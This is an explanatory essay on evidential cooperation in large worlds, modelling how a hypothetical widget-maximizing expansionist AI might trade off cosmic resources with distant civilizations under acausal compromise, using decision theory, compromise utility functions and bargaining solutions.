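# How Acausal Compromise Would Change an Expansionist AI's Use of Cosmic Resources

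## The expansionist AI, and how civilizations that never meet could cooperate

An expansionist AI settles all the space it can reach and uses the resources there for its own goals. No one has built one, but it is a limiting case for thinking about how much of the universe a single set of goals could govern. Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other. If it works, it works because their decisions correlate or because each can predict the other. When agents cooperating this way all give weight to one another's values, the resulting policy is an acausal compromise. An expansionist AI that joined such a compromise might use its galaxies, stars and planets differently than if it acted alone, and how differently depends on what it would have done otherwise.

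### The default

Suppose an AI values widgets, a stand-in for any product, and values them linearly, so twice as many widgets are twice as good, however many there are already. For this AI, the last galaxy is worth as much as the first, and if it leaves a galaxy alone, it loses all the widgets that galaxy could have produced.

Olson (2016), in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, extends the expectation well beyond linear values. On this account, a sufficiently powerful AI will tend towards extreme expansion whatever its utility function (the score it tries to maximize), unless its designers take explicit care to prevent it, because matter and energy are useful for nearly any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The general claim is a conjecture about idealized maximizers. The inference is much more direct for an AI with linear values,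 since more resources mean more widgets.

The engineering looks feasible in theory. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe a self-copying probe with a payload of 30 grams, which would land on a planet or asteroid and build more probes from the material there. They support this figure with examples from nature, such as the smallest acorn, which weighs a gram and grows into a tree that produces more acorns. Their cautious upper limit for the payload is 500 tons. They calculate that launching probes towards the whole reachable universe would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours.

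The reachable region of an AI that starts from Earth now is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are today. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and in the standard cosmological model the expansion is accelerating, so even light sent from Earth today would never reach galaxies that are now beyond that distance. Ord (2021) calls this region the "affectable universe" in *The Edges of Our Universe*. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle observe today. Slower travel shrinks the region steeply, because volume is proportional to the cube of distance. Probes that kept up half the speed of light would reach an eighth of those galaxies, about 2.5 billion, and probes at a tenth of light speed would reach only 20 million.

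About three galaxies become unreachable every year, which Ord points out is only one part in five billion of the total. An AI with a linear value would therefore wait a year if doing so improved its chance of success, or what it could make of each galaxy, by any larger proportion.

These limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant, and cosmologists have become less sure that it does. The DESI Collaboration combined its results with other data and found evidence, at three to four sigma, that dark energy varies. The review *ΛCDM* (2025) reports this finding but warns of shortcomings in the formula behind it. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that some of the new data hint at a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe collapse. If the expansion instead continued forever without accelerating, an AI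 with enough time could in principle reach any galaxy. Civilizations permanently out of contact would then have to be somewhere more exotic, such as a separate universe.

### A case with a thousand galaxies

Suppose one AI controls 1,000 galaxies, about as many as the Virgo Cluster contains, and each galaxy yields one widget-unit when the AI converts it completely. The numbers are illustrative, and the galaxies are interchangeable.

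By default the AI converts everything and gets 1,000 widget-units. If it spares ten galaxies, it gets 990. Because it values widgets linearly, losing those ten units is exactly as bad for it as losing ten out of twenty would be. For the same reason, it is indifferent between 500 galaxies for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or none. It will therefore give up a galaxy whenever it expects more than one widget-unit in return, no matter where the return comes from, as long as it values widgets there. Nobody within its own borders offers such a return.

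### Hofstadter's donation game

The argument that a return might come from elsewhere starts with a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter presented in *Scientific American* in 1983. In the version given in Oesterheld (2017), *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), twenty people receive the same letter. Each must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and answering D adds $5 to one's own. Each player cares only about her own bank balance, and all of them learn from the letter that they think alike about problems of this kind.

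| One's own answer | All 19 others answer C | All 19 others answer D |
|---|---|---|
| C | $38 | $0 |
| D | $43 | $5 |

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. What a player writes on her card doesn't change what the others write, so she treats the number of other cooperators as a fixed number, *k*. C then pays her 2*k* dollars and D pays her 2*k* + 5, so D earns her $5 more for every *k* from 0 to 19. If all twenty players reason this way, without error, each gets $5, when each could have had $38 if everyone had chosen C.

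Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how well things are likely to go given that one performs them. A player's own answer is evidence about the answers of people who think as she does. Let *p* be the probability that another player cooperates given that she does, and *q* the probability that another player cooperates given that she defects. She expects 38*p* dollars from C and 38*q* + 5 from D, so C is better whenever *p* − *q* exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. For exact copies in identical circumstances, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so she chooses between $38 and $5. Near-copies also exceed the threshold, as do people much less alike. Adding players lowers the threshold because each cooperator pays everyone else. With 1,001 players, it is a quarter of a percentage point.

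Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Oesterheld cites a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, in which about 30% of professional philosophers took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% took the other side. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards the causal side. Experiments cannot settle the disagreement, because when a player cooperates with her copies and collects $38, a causal decision theorist will say that the copies would have cooperated anyway and that she gave up $5. Like evidential decision theory, several newer rivals to causal decision theory recommend cooperation in this game, and Oesterheld's argument does not depend on which of them is right.

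Hofstadter tried a version of the game on friends and colleagues. Martin Gardner, the mathematics writer, called it a "horrible dilemma" and defected. Another participant flipped a coin, which came up for cooperation. People on Earth rarely reason similarly enough for one person's choice to be good evidence of another's, and they usually know too much about each other. If a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the answers tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect, the player's own choice gives her almost no further evidence about theirs. She can get $2 by cooperating or $7 by defecting, so she should defect even on the evidential view.

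### From twenty players to a large universe

The light we see from galaxies beyond the reachable region left them billions of years ago, and light that leaves them today will never reach us. We therefore cannot learn what a civilization there is deciding now, which is one reason the argument may fit distant civilizations better than neighbours. Oesterheld finds the other features of the game among distant civilizations too. Some agents in a large universe reason alike but want different things. They cannot influence one another's choices, but one of them can sometimes do a great deal for another's values while sacrificing little of its own.

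His example is an agent who wants only to reduce suffering and lives in a place where little suffering is left. It can reduce suffering slightly more, which it values at 1, or create a flourishing society that agents elsewhere would value at 100. Far away, an agent who cares about art and interesting things has almost nothing left to make interesting in its own world, but could easily relieve much of the suffering there. Both would gain if each helped the other. If they think alike, each has reason to treat its own decision to help as evidence that the other will help too.

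For the AI with 1,000 galaxies, D means converting them all to widgets. C means using some of them for things that distant civilizations value, when those civilizations would gain much more than the AI would lose by having fewer widgets. (How much weight each civilization's values should get is a further problem.) If the AI's reasoning leads it to C, it should expect similar reasoning to lead others to C, including some that can make widgets with few resources.

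The argument works only if many such others exist. According to Ord, cosmologists generally believe that galaxies continue in much the same pattern beyond every boundary that can be drawn around us, and that the whole universe is far larger than the part inside any of those boundaries, even if it is finite. Some theories add further universes. Oesterheld notes that an AI that thought all this only 50% likely might still act on it, because its decision matters more if there are many correlated agents. If the universe is infinite, however, the total number of widgets may be infinite whatever the AI does. This is a problem for any value that adds things up across the universe, with or without cooperation, and the widget calculations assume that there is some way around it.

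The argument also needs agents who share the AI's way of deciding but not its values. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* gives the intuition: someone offered apples for pressing a button and someone offered money face the same decision, provided they want their rewards equally. What a mind wants may have little to do with how it reasons. The post calls this assumption far from trivial. The donation game also leaves out part of the problem, because no two players in it share a bank account, whereas a large universe probably contains many other widget-maximizers. The AI's choice is evidence about what they will do as well, so if it gives up galaxies, it should expect them to do the same.

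Every conclusion about how cooperation would redirect the AI's resources depends on this kind of reasoning being sound. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that such reasoning should guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and probably doubts it for advanced superintelligences too.

### Correlation, mutual prediction and physical contact

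Cooperation that rests only on correlation is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. CLR's *Overview* gives an older name, multiverse-wide superrationality, after Hofstadter's term for cooperation among people who reason alike. Finnveden writes in *Implications of ECL* that, in practice, under ECL one should benefit the values of those whose decisions might correlate with one's own.

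In acausal trade, by contrast, each agent models the other, for instance from knowledge of its source code, and helps only if it predicts help in return. This reasoning risks becoming circular, because the first agent must work out what the second predicts it will do, and that depends on the decision the first is still making. Oesterheld cites 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues showing that programs that can read each other's code can sometimes avoid this circularity and cooperate. An AI that relied on ECL would not need this modelling, because it could predict what similar agents will do from its own decision. It would still need some idea of what those agents value in order to help them.

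ECL also doesn't require direct repayment. An AI that values widgets may help a civilization that can do nothing to produce them, because it expects that some third civilization, reasoning the same way, will make widgets even though the two will never be in contact. A trader would refuse such a deal, but ECL needs the stronger assumption that the AI's own choice is informative about agents whose values differ from its own. The two mechanisms are not entirely distinct, and Oesterheld allows that cooperation by correlation may be a special case of acausal trade.

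Even an AI with no interest in acausal reasoning would have ordinary causal reasons to take into account aliens it will physically meet. In Olson's model, the first civilization to reach a galaxy owns all of it, because its self-copying probes fill the galaxy faster than a rival can cross the space between galaxies. Two expanding civilizations that do not wish to share therefore end up with a hard border between them, where each can watch the other, then threaten it, fight it or bargain with it. By Ord's figures, two civilizations that both set out today can come into contact only if they now lie within about 33 billion light years of each other, twice the radius of the reachable region. Civilizations that started early enough could meet across larger distances. Acausal cooperation has a distinctive role between civilizations that are too far apart to ever meet.

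### Caring about places out of reach

This gives the AI a reason to change course only if it has universe-wide values, meaning that it cares about what happens in places it can never reach. Suppose each of its 1,000 galaxies would yield one widget-unit, and that cooperating means giving up ten of them but gives the AI reason to expect 30 more widget-units in distant regions than if it defected. An AI that values widgets everywhere would cooperate, because 990 + 30 = 1,020 is more than 1,000. If it valued only the widgets in its own galaxies, cooperating would reduce its total from 1,000 to 990, so it would keep everything, even if it accepted evidential decision theory and the existence of countless similar agents. Much therefore depends on whether the AI's goal happens to extend beyond its own galaxies, a detail that would make no difference to its behaviour if it were alone in the universe.

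An AI could also value distant widgets less than local ones without ignoring them. Oesterheld infers that most people are somewhat altruistic but care more about near events than far ones, since many would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond but give little to distant strangers. If the AI counted a distant widget as a fraction *d* of a local one, it would cooperate in the example only if 30*d* exceeded 10, meaning that a distant widget counted for more than a third of a local one.

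The same condition applies to the civilizations that the AI might help. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a species well versed in decision theory that cares only about other Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs. The AI could therefore do nothing with its 1,000 galaxies that would benefit them, however closely their reasoning matched its own.

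## How a compromise becomes a rule for using resources

An AI with universe-wide values that accepts the case for cooperation still has to decide how much to give up, and for whom. Players in the donation game only had to choose between two letters, but an AI with 1,000 galaxies can use each galaxy in many ways, and each use helps some distant civilizations more than others. To find a rule, Oesterheld starts with a case in which every agent faces the same decision, then drops that assumption.

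### When everyone faces the same choice

Suppose that *n* agents are perfectly correlated, so that all of them make the same choice. Their goals are independent, meaning that a gain for one is on average neutral for the rest. Each agent can produce a benefit *s* for its own values, or a benefit *h* for each of *k* cooperators whom it picks at random from the *n*. If it serves itself, so does everyone else, and it gets *s*. If it helps, all *n* agents help, and each of them has a *k*/*n* chance of picking it. It can then expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *h*, which is *kh*, so it should help whenever

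*kh* > *s*.

The compromise gives the AI's own values no priority. If a galaxy could provide either one widget-unit for the AI or the equivalent of 0.4 units for each of three other civilizations, the AI should use it to help them, because 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is more than 1. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, likewise recommends promoting the values of other agents who engage in ECL wherever one can do so more efficiently than promoting one's own.

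The rule assumes that help goes only to cooperators. If only one civilization in ten cooperated and the cooperators spread their help evenly over all civilizations, each cooperator would receive a tenth of *kh*. Oesterheld therefore allows cooperators to leave out agents who don't cooperate in this way at all, but he warns against looking for reasons to exclude other cooperators. An AI that did so, for instance because some of them can't help make widgets, would have evidence that others were looking for reasons to exclude it.

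### Weaker correlation

Now take two agents whose decisions often match but not always. As in the donation game, the choice turns on how much likelier the other is to cooperate if one cooperates oneself, P(C|C), than if one defects, P(C|D). Cooperating brings P(C|C) × *h*. Defecting brings *s* for certain, plus P(C|D) × *h*, since the other agent may help anyway. Cooperating is therefore better if

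*h* > *s* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

If each agent is 80% likely to do what the other does, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The AI would then give up a galaxy worth one widget-unit to it only if the other civilization gained more than 5/3, or about 1.67, units in return. If the two probabilities were just one percentage point apart, the other civilization would have to gain more than 100 units.

Oesterheld expects the number of agents to make up for weak correlation. If one's cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, one can expect ten million more cooperators. But in a larger population, one also has more agents to help. In the model with *n* agents, these effects cancel, so size alone does not lower the threshold.

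The calculation changes when many agents share the same values, because helping those values benefits all of them at once. Suppose that values come in many equally common kinds, and that each agent can add *s* to its own kind or *h* to another kind picked at random. The AI's choice changes what it should expect from other widget-maximizers, and also from strangers who might make widgets. Both effects grow with the population, so the decision depends on their ratio. Suppose that choosing to help another kind raises the AI's estimate of the chance that others do the same, by three percentage points for fellow widget-maximizers and by one for everyone else. Then *h* must be more than three times *s* for the compromise to be worthwhile. If both shifts were a thousand times smaller, the threshold would be the same. Very weak correlations can therefore support a compromise, as long as the AI's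 correlation with strangers is not much weaker than its correlation with its own kind.

### One utility function for everyone

Real choices are less symmetric. Civilizations differ in what they want, own and know, so it is hard to say which action of one corresponds to which action of another. If the AI gives up ten of its 1,000 galaxies, it is unclear what to expect from a civilization with a single planet. Oesterheld's solution is for the cooperating agents to share a compromise utility function, which is a weighted sum of their individual utility functions. Each agent then does whatever maximizes this function in its own region, given its situation.

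The reason for using a sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. (His proof contained an error, which later authors repaired.) It assumes that the agents rank gambles by expected utility, and that the compromise does too. It then adds one condition: if every agent likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise must rank it at least as high. Any compromise that meets the condition is equivalent to

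*U* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where *u*ᵢ is the utility function of agent *i* and λᵢ is a weight of zero or more. The theorem does not fix the weights. An AI that put all the weight on widgets would satisfy it.

The sum becomes practical if utilities add up across regions. An AI that counts widgets has a utility function of this kind, because its total is the widgets in region 1 plus the widgets in region 2, and so on. So does a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of all beings. Oesterheld considers additivity a natural assumption for agents too far apart to interact. If it holds for every *u*ᵢ, it holds for *U* as well, and agent *j*'s contribution to *U* is

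λ₁*u*₁,ⱼ(*a*ⱼ) + λ₂*u*₂,ⱼ(*a*ⱼ) + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,ⱼ(*a*ⱼ),

where *a*ⱼ is what agent *j* does and *u*ᵢ,ⱼ is how much agent *i* values it. No one else's action appears in this expression. If each agent maximizes its own part, together they maximize the whole, and none of them needs to know what the others are doing.

Suppose the AI gives widgets a weight of 1, the values of civilization A a weight of 0.4 and those of civilization B a weight of 0.9. It can turn a galaxy into one unit of widgets, three units of something only A values, or something worth one unit to A and one to B. These uses score 1, 1.2 and 1.3, so it picks the last. The calculation doesn't reserve a share of each region for each value, so if the scores are the same for every galaxy, the AI puts all 1,000 to that use. It then makes no widgets itself and has to rely on distant agents to make them.

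Some values are not additive. Someone might want a certain theorem to be proved at least once, anywhere, and gain nothing from a second proof. Others care about average welfare across the universe or, perhaps, about biodiversity. In such cases, an agent may not be able to work out what to do from the sum of everyone's values. Oesterheld adapts a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which twenty people can each send in their name, and those who do win a billion dollars each if there are exactly five of them. Adding up everyone's winnings shows that five people should send in their names, but not which five. The best that twenty similar people can do is to each send in their name with a probability of one in four, which succeeds about 20% of the time. If each had been given a number from 1 to 20, they might all guess that numbers 1 to 5 should do it, but distant civilizations have no such numbering.

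Oesterheld also argues that everyone should use the same weights, but he did not formally prove that anything else wastes potential gains. Treutlein (2023) proved this in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* for additive utilities and smooth trade-offs. In that setting, unless all agents maximize the same weighted sum, some change would make at least one better off and none worse off.

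For example, suppose two agents each give their own values twice as much weight as the other's. The first stops helping the second when giving up one more unit of its own value would bring the second exactly two. The second stops helping the first at the same ratio. If both then help slightly more, each loses a little and receives about twice as much from the other. They can both keep gaining this way until they use the same weights.

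### The dispute over weights

Agents that agree to use the same weights still have to decide what those weights should be. Oesterheld rejects weights that favour one's own values, because an agent that adopts them has evidence that others favour theirs. Impartial weights can still give civilizations unequal influence. If the AI knows very little about what a civilization wants, it will rarely find a way to help that civilization, however large its weight.

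Harsanyi suggested counting everyone's utility equally, which is what people might choose if they didn't know whose position they would occupy. But utility has no natural unit. An AI's preferences are the same whether it scores outcomes in widgets or in thousands of widgets, yet the first scale gives widgets a thousand times as much weight in the sum.

Range normalization removes this ambiguity by setting each agent's best possible outcome to 1 and its worst to 0. Oesterheld explains why some agents would refuse the resulting compromise. If a beggar and a millionaire want different things and their wishes count equally, the millionaire has to spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return. She would do better to refuse, and so might an AI with 1,000 galaxies asked to compromise on these terms with a civilization that has one planet.

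Equal wealth would not make the method fair. Oesterheld imagines two agents. One cares mostly about a single state of the world that is almost never attainable. The other divides all states into good and bad, and everyday choices often decide which kind comes about. Almost every decision would favour the second agent, because there is nearly always a good chance of moving its score from 0 to 1. The method may not work at all for linear values. If there is no limit to how many widgets could exist, for example, there is no best outcome to set to 1.

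Oesterheld himself proposes weights that give every cooperator the same expected gain. This still requires comparing one agent's gains with another's, but a mistake would only divide the gains unevenly, whereas a bad normalization can leave someone with a loss. He admits that the proposal is incomplete. It doesn't settle whether to measure an agent's gain against a world without any compromise, what the agent should expect if it defected, or a compromise among everyone else. Suitable weights also may not exist. In his game where three players with known holdings share cakes, no fixed weights reliably benefit all three.

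He saw promise in variance normalization, which rescales utility functions so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt had shown that, under certain assumptions, this gives everyone the same voting power. Treutlein objects that it can leave an agent worse off than no compromise would. In his two-player example, player 1 can give up one unit to bring player 2 three. Player 2's only alternative to its selfish choice would leave player 2 one unit worse off and player 1 three units worse off. Maximizing the normalized sum therefore requires player 1 to help and player 2 to stick with its selfish choice, so player 1 loses a unit and gets nothing in return.

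The example is weaker than it looks, because no compromise could make player 1 better off. Treutlein's model excludes such cases by assuming that everyone can gain. The example does show that variance normalization can require a sacrifice even when no compromise would benefit everyone. Treutlein leaves open whether it also fails when such a compromise exists.

Resources also complicate equal gains. Suppose the compromise allots a fixed gain to widgets, however many widget-maximizers take part. A widget-maximizer that knows another has already joined then gains nothing by adding its own 1,000 galaxies. Oesterheld suggests making each value's gains proportional to the resources its supporters contribute. He points to the Shapley value, a standard game-theory measure of how much each member adds to a group.

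A powerful AI might favor weighting values by power for the wrong reason. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* uses the term "superrationalizing" for the mistake an agent makes when it believes it is following a rule everyone would choose, but chose the rule because of some advantage peculiar to itself. If the AI weights values by power because it owns 1,000 galaxies, it has no evidence that civilizations with one planet will do the same. It would need a reason that is equally convincing to them, such as the need to give large contributors an incentive to join.

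### Weights fixed in advance

What counts as an equal gain also depends on what the agents know when they set the weights. In Oesterheld's example, two agents will each control a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Each will choose between a button that sends cake to itself and one that sends 20% more cake to the other agent. They reason identically but cannot communicate, and at first they don't know which flavour the machine makes.

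Let a cake be worth 2 to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other, and let the selfish button send one cake. If both flavours are equally likely, three policies give these results:

| Policy | Agent who prefers the flavour | The other agent | Average for each agent beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both set the weights after learning the flavour | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
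| Both keep to the equal weights they chose beforehand | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Before the agents know the flavour, their positions are symmetric, and the obvious choice is equal weights, which give all the cake to whoever likes it more. Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla, and agent 1 stands to get nothing. It would now prefer weights that count its own utility double, which would make the agents send each other the larger portion. But if both agents are disposed to reset the weights at this point, each can expect only 1.8 at the outset, rather than the 2.2 it could expect if both kept to the original plan.

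An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation, even if that policy has since turned out badly for it. An updateless AI would therefore keep to the compromise's original weights even if it found its galaxies ill-suited to making widgets. Oesterheld doubts that such discoveries would often justify large changes anyway, because the AI would need to know what opportunities agents have throughout the universe to tell whether the compromise is a bad deal.

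Updatelessness also weakens the case for weighting by power. If the AI judges the compromise as if it didn't yet know how much it would own, ending up with 1,000 galaxies gives it no reason to ask for more. How much weight power should get therefore depends on how much the AI should pretend not to know. Treutlein points out a limit to this pretence, which is that even an updateless agent starts with some beliefs, and a rational agent will not join a compromise that looks like a loss on those beliefs.

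### A bargain without negotiation

Treutlein treats the problem as bargaining, although the agents cannot make or hear offers. The hope is that agents who reason alike will settle on the same solution if it follows from simple and plausible principles. In the model, each of *n* agents occupies its own region and has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances. The number of agents is finite, and their utilities are finite and additive. All the agents use evidential decision theory and commit to a policy once. They also start from the same probabilities for each type and know that they do, an assumption Treutlein calls unrealistic, at least for humans.

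An agent of type *t* assigns probability *p*(*t*′|*t*) to any other agent's being of type *t*′. When *n* is large, what the agent produces for itself is a negligible part of everything it cares about. A compromise therefore benefits type *t* if

the sum of *p*(*t*′|*t*) × *G*(*t*′) over all other types is greater than *p*(*t*|*t*) × *L*,

where *G*(*t*′) is what type *t* gains from the average cooperating agent of type *t*′, and *L* is what it loses for each agent of its own type that cooperates. Suppose that cooperating costs each widget-maximizer ten of its 1,000 galaxies. If a quarter of all agents are widget-maximizers with the same holdings, the others must make more than 3.3 widget-units each on average to compensate. If nine tenths are, each of the few others must make more than 90.

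A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how a large population can favor cooperation. Each agent is equally likely to be one of two types. By cooperating, an agent gives 2 units to every agent of either type, itself included. By defecting, it gives 3 units to every agent of its own type, itself included, and nothing to the other type. With one other player, an agent can expect at most 4 units from cooperating and 4.5 from defecting, even if their decisions match perfectly. With ten other players whose decisions also match, it can expect 22 from cooperating and 18 from defecting, because the extra help it receives from the others outweighs the 1 unit it loses from its own action.

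How much there is to gain depends on how fast the returns to resources diminish. Treutlein works through two cases with two types that have equal resources and split the gains symmetrically. In one, utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on a value, and in the other with their logarithm, which flattens out sooner. The formulas give these gains over selfish behaviour, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case:

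| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, an agent that thinks the other type is rare gains less because it expects to meet fewer helpers and each helper does less for it. When an agent gives the other type a probability of 1/4, only a tenth of the expected utility it produces goes to that type. Each type mostly serves its own values, even though both are maximizing the same sum. Impartial weights can therefore leave an AI making mostly widgets if agents of every type expect many of their own kind elsewhere. The widget-maximizer has linear returns, which fit neither column.

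Treutlein then asks which compromise such agents would settle on. One constraint is that each agent's action should be its best option given what that action indicates about the others. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn calls an outcome that meets this constraint a dependency equilibrium. The constraint rules out very little, because any outcome that leaves every agent at least as well off as selfish behaviour can meet it. For example, the agents could consistently all expect a generous compromise or all expect a stingy one.

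Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The units in which each agent measures utility don't affect the result, because changing them multiplies every possible product by the same factor. The solution also gives more to values with more supporters. If two agents share one goal, a third has another, and a fixed benefit is to be divided between the goals, the Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative, gives each goal half.

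One weakness of the Nash solution is that some agents may do better by leaving the compromise. In one example with three agents, each gets 3 if they all act selfishly. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein proves that, with additive utilities, there is always some division that no group has reason to leave, provided that the agents outside the group may form their own compromises but make no threats. That division can leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated, because two agents might give up projects that happened to benefit a third. For example, if the AI stopped making widgets as part of a compromise, a civilization that likes widgets could be worse off.

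### The weight of a stranger's values

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks the narrower question of how much accepting ECL should increase the value people today place on helping civilizations with all kinds of values. He compares benefiting a random distant civilization's values by 1 unit with benefiting one's own values by *x* units, where *x* is less than 1.

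Let *v*(*i*) be the overlap between one's own values and those of civilization *i*. It is 1 if one cares as much about benefiting that civilization's values as one's own, and 0 if one doesn't care about benefiting them at all. Let *f* be the average overlap. Without ECL, helping a random civilization by 1 unit is worth *f*, so one should do it if *x* is below *f*.

Now let *c*(*i*) be the added probability that civilization *i* makes the analogous choice because one makes it oneself. If one chooses one's own values, each civilization becomes more likely to benefit its own by *x*, which is worth *x* times the sum of all *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*). If one chooses to help a random civilization, the others become more likely to do that, which is worth *f* times the sum of all *c*(*i*). Finnveden simplifies the comparison with two averages of *c*(*i*). In *a*, each civilization counts in proportion to its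 overlap with one's own values, and in *b* in proportion to its lack of overlap. One should then help the random civilization if

*x* < *f* + (*b*/*a*)(1 − *f*).

The first term is the agent's existing direct concern for others' values, and the second is what ECL adds. If the agent's choice gives no evidence about what agents with different values choose, *b* is 0 and the threshold stays at *f*. If it gives equally good evidence about everyone, *b*/*a* and the threshold are both 1. The agent should then count a benefit to others' values as much as a benefit to its own, as in Oesterheld's symmetric case.

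Finnveden puts a one-third chance on ending up with simple values, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible, and supposes that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share them. Otherwise he expects more complex values, which 10% of those civilizations would share. These guesses give an *f* of about 0.18. He also guesses that *b*/*a* is a third, which makes the threshold 0.18 + 0.82/3, or about 0.45. That is 2.5 times what it would be without ECL.

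He expects that more thought would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10, but he calls his inputs "terrible" and feels clueless about *b*/*a* in particular. He also finds it a bit shaky to assume that other civilizations face an analogous choice with a similar *x*. His figures leave out civilizations run by AIs that do not share their makers' goals, but he doubts that including them would more than double the result.

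The formula does not settle the dispute over weights either, because someone still has to decide what counts as one unit for a civilization with entirely different values. The range of 1.5 to 10 also assumes an agent that already cares somewhat about alien values. An AI that wants only widgets may have an *f* close to zero, since few evolved civilizations would value widgets. Almost all the weight it gives to others would then come from ECL, and its threshold would be roughly *b*/*a*. If that ratio were a third, the AI would give up a galaxy worth one widget-unit whenever a random civilization gained more than three units from it. If the ratio were one in a hundred, the civilization would have to gain more than about a hundred units.

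## Gains when values have different marginal returns

Under a compromise, the AI would give up galaxies where others would gain much more than it loses. One reason others might gain more is that a galaxy can add more to a value with few galaxies devoted to it than to one with many. A value's marginal return is how much one more unit of resources adds to it. This is constant for a linear value, but for a satiable value it falls to almost nothing as resources increase. Two agents whose values have different marginal returns can often both gain by cooperating, but not always.

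### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Oesterheld imagines two universes, one ruled by a queen who wants to maximize paperclips and the other by a king who wants to maximize staples. They reason alike, know about each other and have a hundred tons of steel each. Every ton the queen makes into staples is a ton she can't make into paperclips, and the king faces the same trade-off. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so they have no reason to cooperate, however strongly their decisions correlate.

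Suppose there are two regions of 1,000 galaxies each. The AI in one cares only about the total number of widgets in the universe, and the AI in the other cares only about the total number of staples. Any galaxy used to make staples can't be used to make widgets.

Diminishing returns alone don't create gains from trade. Suppose the second AI's utility were the logarithm of the total number of galaxies making staples, so that the last few hundred added very little. It would still lose a little by giving one up, and a galaxy in the other region would be worth no more to it than one in its own. The two AIs could swap galaxies one for one, but neither would be better off.

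Increasing returns make sharing harmful. In another version of Oesterheld's story, each monarch becomes more efficient at making a product the more of it they make, so they do best by specializing. Similarly, if an AI's utility were the square of the number of galaxies serving its value in each region, added across regions, it would get 1,000,000 from using all 1,000 galaxies in its own region but only 500,000 (500² + 500²) from using half of each region.

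Oesterheld expects pure conflicts to be rare, partly because one resource can often serve several goals. For example, the citizens of a society can be both happy and virtuous. But two linear values can gain only a limited amount this way. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a case in which one person cares about pleasure, another cares about freedom, and each controls a galaxy. Even if both galaxies achieved 99.999% of what each person could want from them, neither person would get more than twice as much as before. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred different values at once, or a good that everyone already values a little.

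### Two regions with different returns

Now let L be the widget AI, which controls the 1,000 galaxies of region A, and let S be an AI that controls 1,000 galaxies in region B. S has a value that satiates within each region. Its utility is

ln(1 + *a*) + ln(1 + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of galaxies that serve its value in regions A and B, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If both AIs act alone, L gets 1,000 widget-units and S gets ln(1,001), or 6.91. The first galaxy in region B adds 0.69 to S's utility, and the last adds only 0.001. But S has nothing in region A, where one galaxy would also add 0.69, slightly more than S would lose by giving up half of region B. If L used one galaxy in region A for S's value and S used 500 in region B for widgets, L would have 1,499 widget-units and S would be very slightly better off.

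They can do better still by treating the two regions alike:

| Galaxies serving S's value in each region | L's utility | S's utility |
|---|---|---|
| None in A, 1,000 in B (no cooperation) | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| 31 | 1,938 | 6.93 |
| 100 | 1,800 | 9.23 |
| 181 | 1,638 | 10.41 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 12.43 |

If 100 galaxies in each region are used for S's value, L gets 900 widget-units from each region, or 1,800 in all, and S gets 2 × ln(101), or about 9.23. Each AI keeps control of its own galaxies, but L uses 100 of its galaxies for S's value, and S uses 900 of its own to make widgets.

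Both AIs gain if between 31 and 499 galaxies in each region are set aside for S. Maximizing a compromise utility function that gives each widget-unit a weight of 1 and S's utility a weight of *λ* would set aside *λ* − 1 galaxies per region for S. A weight of 101 therefore produces the 100-galaxy division, while a weight of 1 would leave S with nothing. The Nash bargaining solution gives S about 181 galaxies per region.

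According to Treutlein, such gains are possible as long as the regions have different marginal rates of substitution, the rates at which a region can turn one agent's utility into another's. When the AIs act alone, region B can produce about 1,000 widget-units for each unit of utility that S loses, while region A can produce a unit of utility for S by giving up only about 1.4 widget-units. Both AIs can therefore gain if region B shifts resources toward widgets and region A shifts resources toward S's value. Once each region has 100 galaxies serving S's value, the rate in both is about 101 widget-units per unit of S's utility, and no further change can help one AI without hurting the other.

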